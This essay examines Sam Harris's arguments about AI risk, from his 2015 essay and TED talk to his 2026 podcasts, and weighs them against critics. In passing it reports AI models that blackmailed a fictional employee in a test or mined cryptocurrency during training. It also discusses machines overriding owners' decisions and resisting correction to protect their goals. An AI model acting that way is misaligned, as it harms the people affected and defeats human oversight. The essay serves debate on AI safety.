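# Sam Harris's arguments about AI risk and how they have changed

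## Who Sam Harris is and how he took up the subject

Sam Harris is an American writer and podcast host who has argued since 2015 that people will eventually build machines smarter than themselves, and that nobody yet knows how to make such machines safe. He has a degree in philosophy from Stanford University and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles, according to the biography for his podcast, Making Sense (2026). Most of his books, including *The End of Faith*, *The Moral Landscape*, *Free Will* and *Waking Up*, are about religion, ethics and the mind. He also used the title *Waking Up* for a meditation app and, in its early years, for the podcast.

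Harris's background is not in computer science, as he acknowledges. In the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020), the interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that engineers might find a way to keep a very intelligent system's goals stable. Harris replied that he is not a computer scientist and has no good intuitions about whether that is feasible. In April 2026 he described himself as "just a consumer of the news" on AI. He reasons from general claims about what intelligence is and how people behave when something valuable is within reach. Readers can check most of that reasoning without knowing how AI systems work, which is a good part of its appeal. His reasoning is weaker on technical questions, such as how hard it would be to build a safe system, and for those he relies on specialists, most often the computer scientist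 Stuart Russell.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Replying to a listener's question in *Ask Me Anything #1*, Harris (2015) recalled how he had come to the subject a few months earlier. He had not spent much time thinking about AI when Elon Musk, then a friend, brought him to a conference in San Juan. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Musk had recently said in public that AI might be the greatest threat to human survival, perhaps greater than nuclear weapons. Many people took that for hyperbole, but Harris knew that Musk tended to follow subjects in detail, and he was curious, though not yet sure of his own view.

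The meeting was closed to the public, and those attending were mostly the people closest to the work. Some of them, including Musk, wanted to slow AI development and half suspected that it was hopeless. Those building the systems most energetically wanted to persuade everyone else that there was no need to slow down. Harris had been hearing outside the conference that 50 to 100 years would pass before anything "terribly scary or terribly interesting" happened, and he was struck that he almost never heard this from the attendees. Even those offering reassurance conceded that 5 to 10 years could bring rather alarming progress.

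This is one man's recollection of a private meeting, and he names no speaker. It is somewhat more credible because it describes a concession. People who want others to stay calm have little reason to bring the alarming date forward, although they may have done so because people building a technology tend to think it is about to work. The short estimate has also held up better than the long one. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, not quite eight years after the conference, and by January 2023 people inside AI laboratories were calling outsiders to warn them that the world was not ready. But "rather alarming progress" is too vague to test properly, and the two estimates may not have been about the same event.

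The account is slightly at odds with Harris's later argument. Within eighteen months he was telling audiences that the dates don't matter. The only researchers' estimate he gave them was the reassuring one of 50 or 100 years, not the 5 to 10 years that had impressed him in San Juan. His interest in the subject may well have depended on the short dates, even though his later argument does not.

The notes to a This Week in Startups interview, *Sam Harris on threat of AI, chasm btwn insiders & public* (2017), also trace Harris's "most recent obsession" to a conversation with Musk. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million the U.S. would not see 35,000* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Harris dates the end of their friendship to a falling-out over a million-dollar bet on the number of Covid cases in the United States.

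### The texts and their vocabulary

Edge, a website that asked scientists and writers one question a year, chose AI as its subject for 2015. After coming home from Puerto Rico, Harris wrote a short reply, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015). It is the first of his main texts on AI, and he developed it into the most famous, the TED talk he gave in June 2016. By that October, the Future of Life Institute was circulating a summary of the talk, Davey's *Sam Harris TED Talk* (2016).

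Much of the talk comes directly from the essay. In both, Harris describes a machine that does 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, asks how Russia or China would react to news of a breakthrough, and closes with a remark about building a god. For the talk, he set out his case as three assumptions, which he challenged the audience to fault, and added a comparison between people and ants. He left out the essay's question of whose values a superintelligent machine should have and its image of ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip a switch.

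His terms also come from the essay. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can learn and reason across many fields, as people can. A chess program, however strong, does not qualify. Superintelligence is a machine that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Harris nearly merges the two, which many writers treat as separate milestones, perhaps years apart. He calls "human level" a "false goal" because an ordinary computer already has superhuman memory and calculation, so a machine that could also reason generally would start out ahead of people.

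Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want. In 2015 Harris wrote of "the control problem", whose solution would guarantee that an advanced AGI obeyed. The two can differ, since a perfectly obedient machine in the wrong hands would not do what most people want. By the time of the talk he had adopted the newer term and spoke of AI "aligned with our interests".

Neither text uses the term "large language model" (LLM), which means an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In 2015 and 2016 Harris was describing a machine that did not exist, and he did not specify how it would work. People now share lines from the TED talk as comments on chatbots, which he was not discussing.

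The 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute is Harris's fullest statement from the middle of the decade. It covers pandemics, poverty and animal suffering before AI, and Harris answers objections that he didn't have time to address in the talk. After that, the record is mostly podcast episodes, which are hard to use as sources. Non-subscribers hear only the first part of a typical episode, and guests do much of the talking and often make stronger claims than Harris does.

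In February 2018 Harris recorded the Waking Up episode *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was a guest on Making Sense in April 2022. In episode 312, *The Trouble with AI*, Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the limits of current methods and the long-term risks of AGI.

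Several episodes on AI followed in 2025. In June, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose essay *AI 2027* forecasts the next few years of AI development, appeared on Making Sense's *Countdown to Superintelligence* (2025). Yudkowsky returned in September with Nate Soares to discuss their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The public description of that Making Sense (2025) episode attributes to the guests, not to Harris, the view that superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity. In October, Making Sense (2025) carried Harris's introduction to *The Last Invention*, a series by journalists on the hype and fear around AI.

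Two recent episodes of Making Sense are more useful than these for Harris's own opinions, because he speaks at some length in the parts open to everyone. *More From Sam* (2025) is a question-and-answer session from 30 December. *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026) is a conversation from 10 April with Tristan Harris (no relation), who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and became known as a critic of social media.

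Harris has kept returning to AI since April, though the public episode descriptions give topics and not positions. The *All Content* list on his website includes *When Robots Take Over*, with the investor Vinod Khosla. On 17 June he discussed consciousness and the Turing test with Richard Dawkins in the Making Sense episode *Sam Harris Receives the 2026 Richard Dawkins Award* (2026). A July episode covered AI companions and whether AI systems could have moral status, and in November Sherry Turkle came on the show to discuss a new book, *Artificial Intimacy*.

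### Why the danger does not feel like one

Harris opens his TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, with what he calls a failure of intuition, an inability to detect a certain kind of danger. He says he is about to describe how AI could destroy everyone, and predicts that most of his listeners will think it rather cool. He then asks them to suppose he had come instead to convince them of a coming global famine in which their grandchildren, or their grandchildren's grandchildren, would starve. Nobody would enjoy that talk. "Death by science fiction, on the other hand, is fun," he says, and he admits to the same failure: "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk."

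Harris reasons that forecasts of famine and of AI disaster are comparably horrible but produce very different feelings, so the feelings cannot depend on how horrible the forecast is. A sceptic can easily reply that Harris stipulates that he has convinced his listeners about the famine, but has not yet given them a single argument about AI. Nothing is wrong with people who smile at a disaster they do not believe in. The evidence that counts is therefore Harris's admission that he believes the AI forecast and still does not feel the fear. This is only one person's introspection, but it is the right kind of case because disbelief cannot explain the missing fear.

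In 2020 Harris offered something like an explanation when he told the Future of Life Institute that people discount the future steeply and irrationally. They smoke, for example, knowing that it will harm them later. He said they also respond more to a single child down a well than to a famine that kills hundreds of thousands. Both observations are sound psychology, but they don't fit his TED talk well, because people should discount a famine two generations away as much as a superintelligence two generations away. Harris even says in the interview that he gives no thought to the lives his own future grandchildren will have. If so, the talk about famine might not have frightened him.

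So distance is probably not the explanation, or not all of it, and Harris drops it in later versions. At the end of 2025 he told Making Sense listeners that he still found it hard to stay worried, even though he had found no argument that ought to comfort him. He thought this was partly because AI might deliver wonders, whereas a plague or an asteroid offers no benefit.

Sam Harris made the point again in April 2026, after Tristan Harris described AI models that blackmailed a fictional employee in a test and another that began mining cryptocurrency during its training. Although the examples were no longer hypothetical, Sam Harris remarked that they "produce laughter as much as anything else". This time he contrasted AI with land so contaminated by radioactive waste that nobody could live on it for 10,000 years, which, he said, "just sucks". He then told his guest on Making Sense (2026), "It's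 honestly fun to think about getting killed by robots."

Tristan Harris blamed films, which have taught people to watch this catastrophe as entertainment. But the same conversation included a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that reached an enormous audience and, by Ronald Reagan's own account, left him depressed. Sam Harris remembered watching it and agreed that it had worried Reagan. So fiction can frighten people, at least when they already accept that the weapons in it are real. This recalls the sceptic's reply from 2016, that perhaps people don't yet believe in the danger from AI and would fear it if they did.

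Whatever the cause, the observation is not evidence that AI is dangerous. When Harris speaks of failing to have an "appropriate" emotional response, he assumes the danger is real. If the forecast is wrong, amusement is appropriate. At most, the observation weakens one bad argument on the other side, that AI cannot be much of a threat because hardly anyone seems scared. If Harris's own case is typical, even people who accept the threat feel little fear.

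It is more plausible as an explanation of why so little gets done, but still partial. Harris said in April 2026 that people cannot break free of the logic of the arms race. A thoroughly frightened government might race harder. People can also sometimes act without feeling moved. Harris told the Future of Life Institute that sending bed nets to sub-Saharan Africa has never moved him much, although he accepts that it is among the best uses of a charitable dollar. He knew he could not trust himself to keep caring, so he set up an automatic donation instead of trying to work up the emotion.

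## Why Harris expects machines smarter than people

In his TED talk, Harris assumes that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that humans are not at the peak of intelligence, or probably anywhere near it. He concludes that anyone who accepts all three assumptions has to admit that people are building "some sort of god".

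The conclusion does not quite follow from the assumptions Harris lists. Engineers could still fail to build a machine smarter than themselves, because their improvements might get smaller and smaller, or their methods might stop producing gains far below the human level. Harris supplies the missing step almost in passing, when he remarks that "any progress is enough". His argument depends heavily on this remark, which is easier to fault than the listed assumptions.

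### Intelligence, consciousness and what they run on

Harris calls the claim about information processing "a little bit more than an assumption" because machines already do some narrow tasks better than any person, and brains, which are made only of atoms, can think flexibly about many things. In the 2015 essay, Harris attributed general intelligence to the "1,200 cc of salty porridge" in people's heads and saw no reason why a sufficiently advanced digital computer couldn't have it too.

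But brains only show what brains can do, so Harris needs substrate independence to extend the argument to computers. This is the claim that a mental ability depends on how a system processes information, not on the material that does the processing. Arithmetic is the clearest case, since a sum comes out the same on an abacus, on a phone and in someone's head. Digestion is different, because even a perfect simulation of a stomach can't digest food.

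Harris is confident that intelligence, like arithmetic, does not depend on the material that carries it out. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that you could take the top 200 things people do with their minds and start checking off the ones computers can do. He said computers could already recognise faces and voices: "It's just not something you need meat to do." He was much less sure about consciousness. Whether it results from information processing was still an "if", he said, but the claim that information processing does not depend on its material was "more than an 'if'". He called consciousness "orthogonal" to the question of AGI, which need only be more competent than people and need not feel anything.

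This separation lets him avoid a long argument about whether a machine could have experiences. It also affects how bad he thinks the outcome could be. In December 2015, six months before the TED talk, he discussed AI with David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the quantum theory of computation. In the transcript, *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), he said that a conscious machine far happier and more creative than people would matter more morally than they do. He thought the worst case was a godlike machine with no experience at all. He found it plausible that consciousness would accompany human-level intelligence, but he could conceive of an intelligent machine without it.

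Some people deny that brains process information, which is the starting point of Harris's argument. In *Complexity & Stupidity*, Harris (2016) called that view "fairly delusional" and discussed it with David Krakauer, a mathematical biologist who runs the Santa Fe Institute. Krakauer used the engineer Claude Shannon's definition of information as a reduction in uncertainty. A driver with directions arrives sooner than one who wanders at random, and the time saved measures the information in the directions. Brains plainly handle information of this kind, and engineers have used Shannon's theory to build cochlear implants and robotic limbs.

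Computing in Alan Turing's sense describes the brain less well. Krakauer pointed out that a brain constantly rewires itself and still functions after a surgeon cuts the connection between its halves, whereas sticking a pencil in a processor stops a computer. Harris agreed that nobody thinks the brain is built like today's computers.

It is safe to say that brains process information, but this alone doesn't show that a digital computer could do everything a brain does. Deutsch, who does not share Harris's fears, supplied the missing step, and it is the best support for Harris's first assumption. According to a principle Deutsch calls the universality of computation, any general-purpose computer with the right program and enough memory and time can carry out any transformation of information, including the creation of knowledge. If he is right, a computer made of silicon could be intelligent,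 though finding the right program might be hard.

### Whether progress must continue, and whether any progress will do

Harris says in the talk that the rate of progress doesn't matter. He argues that people don't need Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or any other exponential growth, and that they "just need to keep going".

This is mathematically wrong, because a machine can improve forever without reaching the human level. Suppose its score on some scale goes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The score never passes 1, so if people score 2, the machine will never catch up. Harris can reply that the human brain exists, so human-level intelligence is physically possible. That is a good reply, but any particular way of building machines could still have a lower ceiling. The brain also gives no evidence about what is possible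 above the human level.

Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling. Yearly gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, but they take over 12,000 years to reach 10. Harris would count that as success because the machines would eventually surpass people, but progress that slow would give nobody alive today reason to worry.

Harris uses an image of two doors to argue that people will keep improving computers. Behind the first, computers permanently stop getting better. He suggests that a nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid or, jokingly, Justin Bieber becoming president could cause this. Behind the second, machines improve year after year until they are smarter than people. He argues that only a disaster that wrecked civilisation could prevent this, because intelligence is too valuable to give up and people want cures for Alzheimer's and cancer.

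The picture leaves out the possibility that governments could agree to stop building more capable general systems without a catastrophe forcing them to. Harris addressed this briefly in December 2025, when he told Making Sense listeners that he wanted a global approach to the problem but did not think stopping AI development was "in the cards under any regime". He may well be right, but this is a judgement about politics and needs political evidence, which the two doors do not provide.

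Harris's best reason for expecting machines smarter than people comes from his 2015 essay, where he compares AI with synthetic biology. He writes that the most dangerous things one could do in biology are not the most tempting, commercially or ethically, whereas in AI the most powerful methods, such as letting a machine improve itself, are also the riskiest. Restraint among biologists is therefore poor evidence that AI companies would hold back. He also found never building an AGI nearly as scary as building one, because of the problems an AGI might solve.

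However, people may not have to choose between developing all AI and developing none. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the AI systems that study proteins, win at games and drive cars have very little to do with LLMs. Governments could restrain a few companies and let the rest of the field continue. If Newport is right, some of the cures Harris wants may not require AGI.

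Even a temporary halt would matter, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to make the machines safe. If development stopped for twenty years and then resumed, Harris's forecast would still hold, but the machines would arrive twenty years later.

### How far above people a machine could go

Harris calls his third assumption "the crucial insight". He draws a line of intelligence with a chicken near one end, ordinary people further along, and then John von Neumann, a mathematician on almost everyone's list of the cleverest people ever. He thinks it "overwhelmingly likely" that the line extends much further than anyone now conceives.

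The line itself doesn't support this, since everything on it is at or below von Neumann. The brain's physical limits are better evidence. A brain has to fit inside a skull and, as Krakauer noted, run on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution, working within those limits, had produced the best mind that physics allows.

Intelligence may also be too varied to measure on a single scale. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Shermer interviewed in November, asks what "superintelligence" means (*AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer 2026). Harris addresses this objection better in his 2020 version of the argument than in the talk. In the 2020 version, he imagines engineers "stacking" one ability on another, as they have already done with calculation and chess. A machine that matched the best person at each of 200 skills would outclass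 every individual, even if it never surpassed the best human at any of them.

Deutsch's more fundamental objection is that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. Harris asked him why a superintelligent alien could explain the universe to people any better than a person could teach quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch answered that the chicken, unlike people, lacks the memory and the knowledge of how to learn a language. He argued that because computation is universal, another mind can differ from a human one only in its knowledge, speed and memory. People have been extending their speed and memory since they invented writing, and implants could extend them further.

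Harris replied by imagining that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and that none of the survivors' descendants ever scored higher. He said there would be no internet and probably no concept of computation, so people would never discover the principle that is supposed to put everything within their reach. Deutsch rejected the premise, because he regards IQ as a kind of knowledge that depends on culture. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel put a less hypothetical version to Deutsch. More than a fifth of Americans in a national literacy survey could not do things like total a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could really explain quantum computing. He also doubted that people could easily expand the speed and memory of their brains.

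Even if Deutsch's principle is true, it may offer little comfort, because it concerns what a mind could do with unlimited time and memory, which people don't have. If someone would need a thousand years to follow a machine's reasoning, being able to follow it in principle makes no practical difference.

Harris thinks speed alone would put machines too far ahead for people to catch up. He imagines an AI no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but a million times faster. In one week it would do a million weeks of work, or about 19,200 years, which he rounds to 20,000. The million comes from comparing the speed of electronic circuits with that of biochemical ones, and a ratio between components does not carry over directly to whole minds. An LLM performs billions of operations for each word it writes, which uses up much of the speed advantage.

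Many kinds of work also involve waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose a ten-year search for an Alzheimer's drug consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting to see whether patients get better. Thinking a million times faster would cut the first five years to less than three minutes, but the search would still take five years, so it would be only twice as fast. A fast thinker might design better trials and need fewer of them, but would still have to wait for the patients' results. Harris's calculation works best for mathematics and much of programming, where nobody has to wait for an experiment.

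Deutsch, talking about history rather than fast machines, said that for most of our species' existence people had the same capacity for creativity as they do now but made almost no progress, because their cultures prevented it. So 20,000 years of thinking can produce very little. Harris could answer that his imaginary researchers already have a scientific culture, and that seems a fair reply.

Deutsch argued that a machine would be one year ahead of people before it was 20,000 years ahead, and that people could use the same technology to keep up. Harris thought the machine might pull that far ahead in minutes or hours. He also suspected that superhuman AI would be easier to build than to connect to a brain, and so would come first. In the TED talk, he gave the same reply to people who expect to merge with their machines. Deutsch found the timing implausible but did not claim that any law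 ruled it out.

Harris's fear of sudden change draws on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. Once machines are better than people at designing machines, they can design better successors, which can design better ones still. The result could be an "intelligence explosion" that quickly leaves human ability behind. Whether this happens depends on how much each round of improvement adds. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed twice the first gain. If each adds nine-tenths as much, the limit is ten times the first gain. The total grows without limit only if the gains stop shrinking or shrink slowly enough, and an explosion also requires the rounds to come quickly.

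Harris does not claim to know whether machines will pass people slowly or in an intelligence explosion. He says in the talk that people "risk" an explosion, and in 2020 he said only that one was possible. His main conclusion doesn't depend on an explosion, since machines could also become smarter than people slowly. Others are now more definite. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he has spent much of the past year and a half arguing that current models lack basic learning abilities.

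### Whether language models are the way there

Harris's argument doesn't depend on LLMs, because if they never led to AGI, he could say that engineers would try something else. But most people who now expect AGI soon expect it to come from LLMs, and some well-qualified critics think they are wrong.

One of them is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, and worked out much of the mathematics of cause and effect. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (January 2026), Harris asked him how close AGI was. Pearl said that LLMs were tremendously impressive but had not brought it much closer, and that more data and computing power would not be enough to get there.

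Pearl's reason is what he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest rung is observing which things occur together, the next is predicting what will happen if somebody intervenes, and the highest is working out what would have happened if things had gone differently. Data from one rung are not enough to answer questions on the next. For instance, hospital records might show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be saving it for the sickest, and it is impossible to tell which from the records alone. Pearl thinks LLMs get round the problem by summarising explanations that doctors have already written, and do not discover any from the data.

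Pearl's mathematics is sound, but the limit it proves applies to certain kinds of data, whatever machine analyzes them. An LLM that reads reports of experiments, or writes and runs programs, has more than correlations to learn from. Pearl would need a further argument to show that it cannot use this material to climb the ladder of causation. He also told Harris that LLMs were a step and not a dead end, and he saw no "computational impediments" to a self-improving AGI that escaped human control. He agrees with Harris that AI could reach that point, and disputes only how it would get there.

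Newport is more dismissive. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, "many, many key technical innovations" are still missing. He says the AI companies avoid this difficulty by claiming that their models will program better versions of themselves, an idea futurists have been promoting since the 1960s. He is right that this claim is no substitute for a technical explanation. But the idea's age isn't evidence against it, and he doesn't identify the missing innovations, so it is hard to tell whether anyone is getting closer to them.

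In 2020, Harris predicted more specifically that machines would eventually surpass people at skills including theorem-proving and software engineering, and he said there was no reason why a computer would not become the best programmer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

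OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final of the leading university programming contest, one more than the best human team, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Ordinary paid work is harder for AI. Anthropic's best public model matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

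Harris deserves limited credit for the forecast because he set no date, so it could not have failed by now. The results still support his first assumption, because proving theorems is among the most demanding things people do with their minds and evidently doesn't require a biological brain. They also count against the idea that LLMs only summarise what people have already written, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They are weaker evidence against Pearl's view, because mathematicians don't have to infer causes from data such as hospital records.

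The length of the proof also bears on the argument with Deutsch. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it, which seems to support Harris. But Michael Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that within five days there was a version of 76,000 lines. Reading that version at the same pace would take less than three days. Deutsch would expect this kind of shortening, although a person could read every line without understanding the proof.

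### Why Harris thinks the date is irrelevant

Harris says in the TED talk that the most common reason people give for not worrying is that AGI is a long way off. One researcher compared worrying about its safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris calls this reasoning "a total non sequitur". He says twice that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely. Without that estimate, a prediction that AGI is 50 years away is not reassuring, because learning to build it safely could take 60.

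Harris borrows an illustration from Stuart Russell in which people receive a message from an alien civilisation: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." They would hardly ignore it just because 50 years is a long time.

The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because the message establishes that the aliens exist and are on their way. A researcher who says that AGI is a century off often means that nobody knows how to build it, and so doubts whether it is coming at all. The date also affects what is worth doing now. People preparing in 2016 for a machine due in 2066 could not know how it would work, and much of their effort might have gone into the wrong design. Harris is right that a distant date doesn't justify ignoring the problem, but it can justify devoting fewer resources to it this year.

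Harris held the same position in 2020. He told the Future of Life Institute that no sane person was worried because they expected AGI "this year or next year", and that his own concern didn't depend on when it would come. He added another of Russell's examples, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the nuclear chain reaction as a pipe dream and Leo Szilard worked out the idea on paper less than 24 hours later. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that they usually expect breakthroughs too late. Plenty of predicted breakthroughs never came. Harris's remark about sane people has also dated, since Newport's essay responded to Anthropic employees who thought that AI might kill billions of people within the next few years.

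By April 2026 Harris was puzzled by Geoffrey Hinton, who helped found the technology behind today's AI. As far as Harris knew, Hinton had for years given little weight to concerns about alignment, and he was now almost as worried as Eliezer Yudkowsky. "I mean, it's not that he got more information really," Harris said on Making Sense. As he understood it, Hinton had changed his mind because progress was suddenly much faster than anyone expected. Harris said this reasoning had "always been a non sequitur from my point of view".

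But the unexpectedly fast progress gave Hinton reason to revise his view of whether machines would reach general intelligence, as well as when. In 2016 nobody knew whether the methods he had pioneered would ever produce anything like it or would level off first. Tristan Harris, the guest, recalled being frustrated at a conference in about 2015 by people who worried about AI, because nothing then came close to the abilities they feared. He too changed his mind when those abilities arrived.

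Sam Harris does not always treat the date as irrelevant. In October 2025, in the Making Sense episode that introduced *The Last Invention*, he said that people had "something like a tightrope walk to perform successfully now", in this generation and "Not a hundred years from now". He can consistently hold that a near date is a good reason to hurry even if a distant one is a bad reason to be calm. But if a near date is a reason to hurry, Hinton's reaction to one should not have puzzled him.

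## Why Harris thinks such machines would be hard to control

Harris doubts that machines smarter than people would reliably do what people wanted. He argues that a superintelligence would be an independent mind whose plans people could not understand. Its goals could differ from people's, and because it would be so much more capable than they are, even a slight difference could be fatal. People might get only one chance to set its starting conditions, because they could not repair a mistake afterwards.

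A machine wouldn't have to hate anyone to be dangerous. In the TED talk, Harris says the worry is that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us". "Slightest" is too strong, because some differences would be harmless, such as a machine sharing every human value but liking jazz a little more than most people do. Omissions are more dangerous, and a more powerful machine can do far more damage because of them. Suppose a town asks a machine to increase its wheat harvest and forgets to mention drinking water. If the machine is weak, it recommends a better fertiliser and the omission doesn't matter. Given the same instruction, a machine that could reroute every river for a hundred miles might grow more wheat and leave the town with nothing to drink.

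The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". A machine that would behave terribly only in situations it never meets does no harm. But it is hard to know which situations a machine will meet, especially if it is clever enough to create new ones.

### Ants and dogs

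Harris uses ants to illustrate how machines could harm people without malice. People don't hate ants, and sometimes step over them on the pavement, but they destroy a colony "without a qualm" when it is in the way of a new building. He says machines could one day treat people with similar disregard, whether or not the machines were conscious.

The comparison is weaker as a forecast. Ants had no part in making people or choosing what people care about, whereas AI developers try to shape and test their machines, however imperfectly. People also destroy ant colonies under building sites but have not exterminated ants, which outnumber them by more than a million to one. To predict the end of humanity from this comparison, Harris has to assume a machine whose projects cover most of the planet, or one with a reason to remove people wherever they are.

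In 2020 Harris gave the Future of Life Institute an analogy that is closer to AI, because the weaker party creates the stronger one. He imagined that dogs had invented people to protect their interests. So far the dogs would be delighted, since their owners make elaborate and arguably irrational sacrifices for them. But if a disease that would kill most of humanity started jumping from dogs to people, and the only way to stop it was to kill every dog, "we would kill all the dogs on a Thursday," Harris said, and the dogs would never understand why.

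The story shows that years of kindness are poor evidence of what will happen once interests conflict. A few months after Harris told it, Denmark ordered the slaughter of all its farmed mink, more than 15 million animals, because the coronavirus was spreading and mutating among them. But farmers were raising those mink for their fur, and people treat dogs better. Rabies from dog bites kills tens of thousands of people a year, and health authorities mostly respond by vaccinating dogs, which they can do because someone invented a vaccine. Harris stipulates that killing the dogs is the only remedy, but the more intelligent the protector, the less often that will be true. A superintelligence that cared about people even moderately might find a way around most conflicts.

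Lucas Perry, the interviewer, objected that people would kill the dogs only because people's values are not perfectly aligned with dogs' values. In the story the dogs invent people but don't choose their goals, and people's wish to survive evolved for reasons unrelated to dogs. Developers have more say over an AI system's goals, though nobody knows whether they have enough.

### Whether a more intelligent machine could stay obedient

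Harris told Perry that people who dismiss the danger are not taking seriously the prospect of "truly independent minds more powerful than our own". He said such a mind could not stay perfectly enslaved forever, because anything that did would "by definition" not be more intelligent than people in every area.

Harris elsewhere uses "intelligence" to mean competence at reasoning and solving problems. That definition doesn't settle whether a more intelligent machine would obey us, because obedience depends on which problems the machine tries to solve. Parents surpass a newborn baby at every intellectual task, yet it can get them out of bed several times a night because they care what happens to it. Parental love shows that greater intelligence doesn't rule out devotion, though it doesn't show how to build a devoted machine.

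Harris also said that growing minds would develop in ways people "by definition" can't anticipate. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't anticipate the moves, but knows the grandmaster is trying to win. People might likewise know what a machine was trying to achieve without being able to predict its method. If the aim was good, they could accept surprises about the method.

Perry then suggested that Harris was assuming a machine's goals would change as it grew more intelligent, whereas a designer might be able to keep them stable. Harris replied, "That's the thing we have to hope for, right?" This is a large concession, because it treats control as an unsolved technical problem rather than as impossible by definition. A moment earlier, he had acknowledged that the problem might be solvable, though it was clearly not trivial.

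Harris pointed to a proposal by Stuart Russell as an example of what might work. In Harris's summary, the machine's ultimate value would be to approximate human values more and more closely, so that it would always listen when people told it to stop. Russell's design relies on the machine starting out unsure what people want. The machine treats their behaviour, including any attempt to switch it off, as evidence of what they want.

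If a machine's only goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, uncertainty about whether a plan will do so gives it a reason to ask first and to accept the answer. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 90% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 10% chance of losing them 20. Going ahead is worth 9 − 2 = 7 points on average. If the machine asks first, and the owner always recognises a bad plan, only good plans go through, so asking is worth 9 points on average.

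That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that the plan is good, or if the owner has poor judgement. If the owner wrongly rejects 30% of good plans and wrongly approves 30% of bad ones, asking is worth only 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7 points, and the machine would serve its owner better by going ahead without permission. Harris had a similar worry, that the machine might have "its own epiphanies" and override people's. The further a machine surpassed people, the less reason it would have to trust their judgement over its own, so Russell's proposal is least secure for the kind of machine Harris fears most.

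### Whose values

Even with a perfect method of giving a machine values, people would still have to choose which values to give it. Harris asked in 2015, "But whose values should count?" He wondered whether everyone should get a vote on the machine's utility function, which is the rule it uses to rank outcomes. He thought inventing an AGI would force people to resolve some "very old (and boring) arguments in moral philosophy".

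Harris returned to the question in the Future of Life Institute interview, saying he did not want a superintelligence to adopt the values of the Taliban or to hold people to the values they used to have. He said people hope to become morally wiser, and a smarter machine could presumably help. But he also imagined a machine with people's best interests at heart concluding that it should "pull the plug on everything", which he said "might even be the right answer".

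Harris wants machines to stay under human control and also to act on moral discoveries. These goals can conflict, because a machine that always stops when people tell it to can't act on a discovery they reject. He does not say which goal he would put first. Most people would presumably prefer the machine that stops, even if they sometimes stopped it by mistake.

Perry suggested, more modestly, that people might be able to make a machine safe without having it learn an idealised version of human values, which he said is the hardest form of the problem. They could then keep debating ethics while the machine waited. Harris has little faith in such debates. When Perry asked him for the world's most important problem, he named people's inability to agree with one another and called it "the master riddle".

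### One chance

Harris says in the TED talk that people seem to have "only one chance" to get the initial conditions right for a superintelligent AI that can change itself. He doesn't spell out why, but the usual argument is that a machine pursuing a goal has reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would then no longer work towards the original one. A mistake in a machine strong enough to resist correction could therefore be permanent.

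The same reasoning offers some support to Perry, because a machine with good goals would have reason to protect them too, even while rewriting its own software. It is also in tension with the 2015 essay, in which Harris writes that a true AGI "would probably acquire new values". If machines guard their goals, the starting conditions matter enormously and later drift is less of a worry, but good starting conditions aren't enough if machines readily acquire new values.

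How many chances people get also depends on how abruptly machines overtake them. If a machine went from harmless to uncontrollable in a few days, nobody would have time to practise. If developers instead build a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, they can learn from every one that is too weak to resist. Carlsmith hopes to control each generation's motives and options well enough to use its labour in making the next one safe. But a model's good behaviour when it can't escape is uncertain evidence of what it would do if it could. Even after a lot of practice, people would eventually face the first machine able to resist them, and they could not fully rehearse for that.

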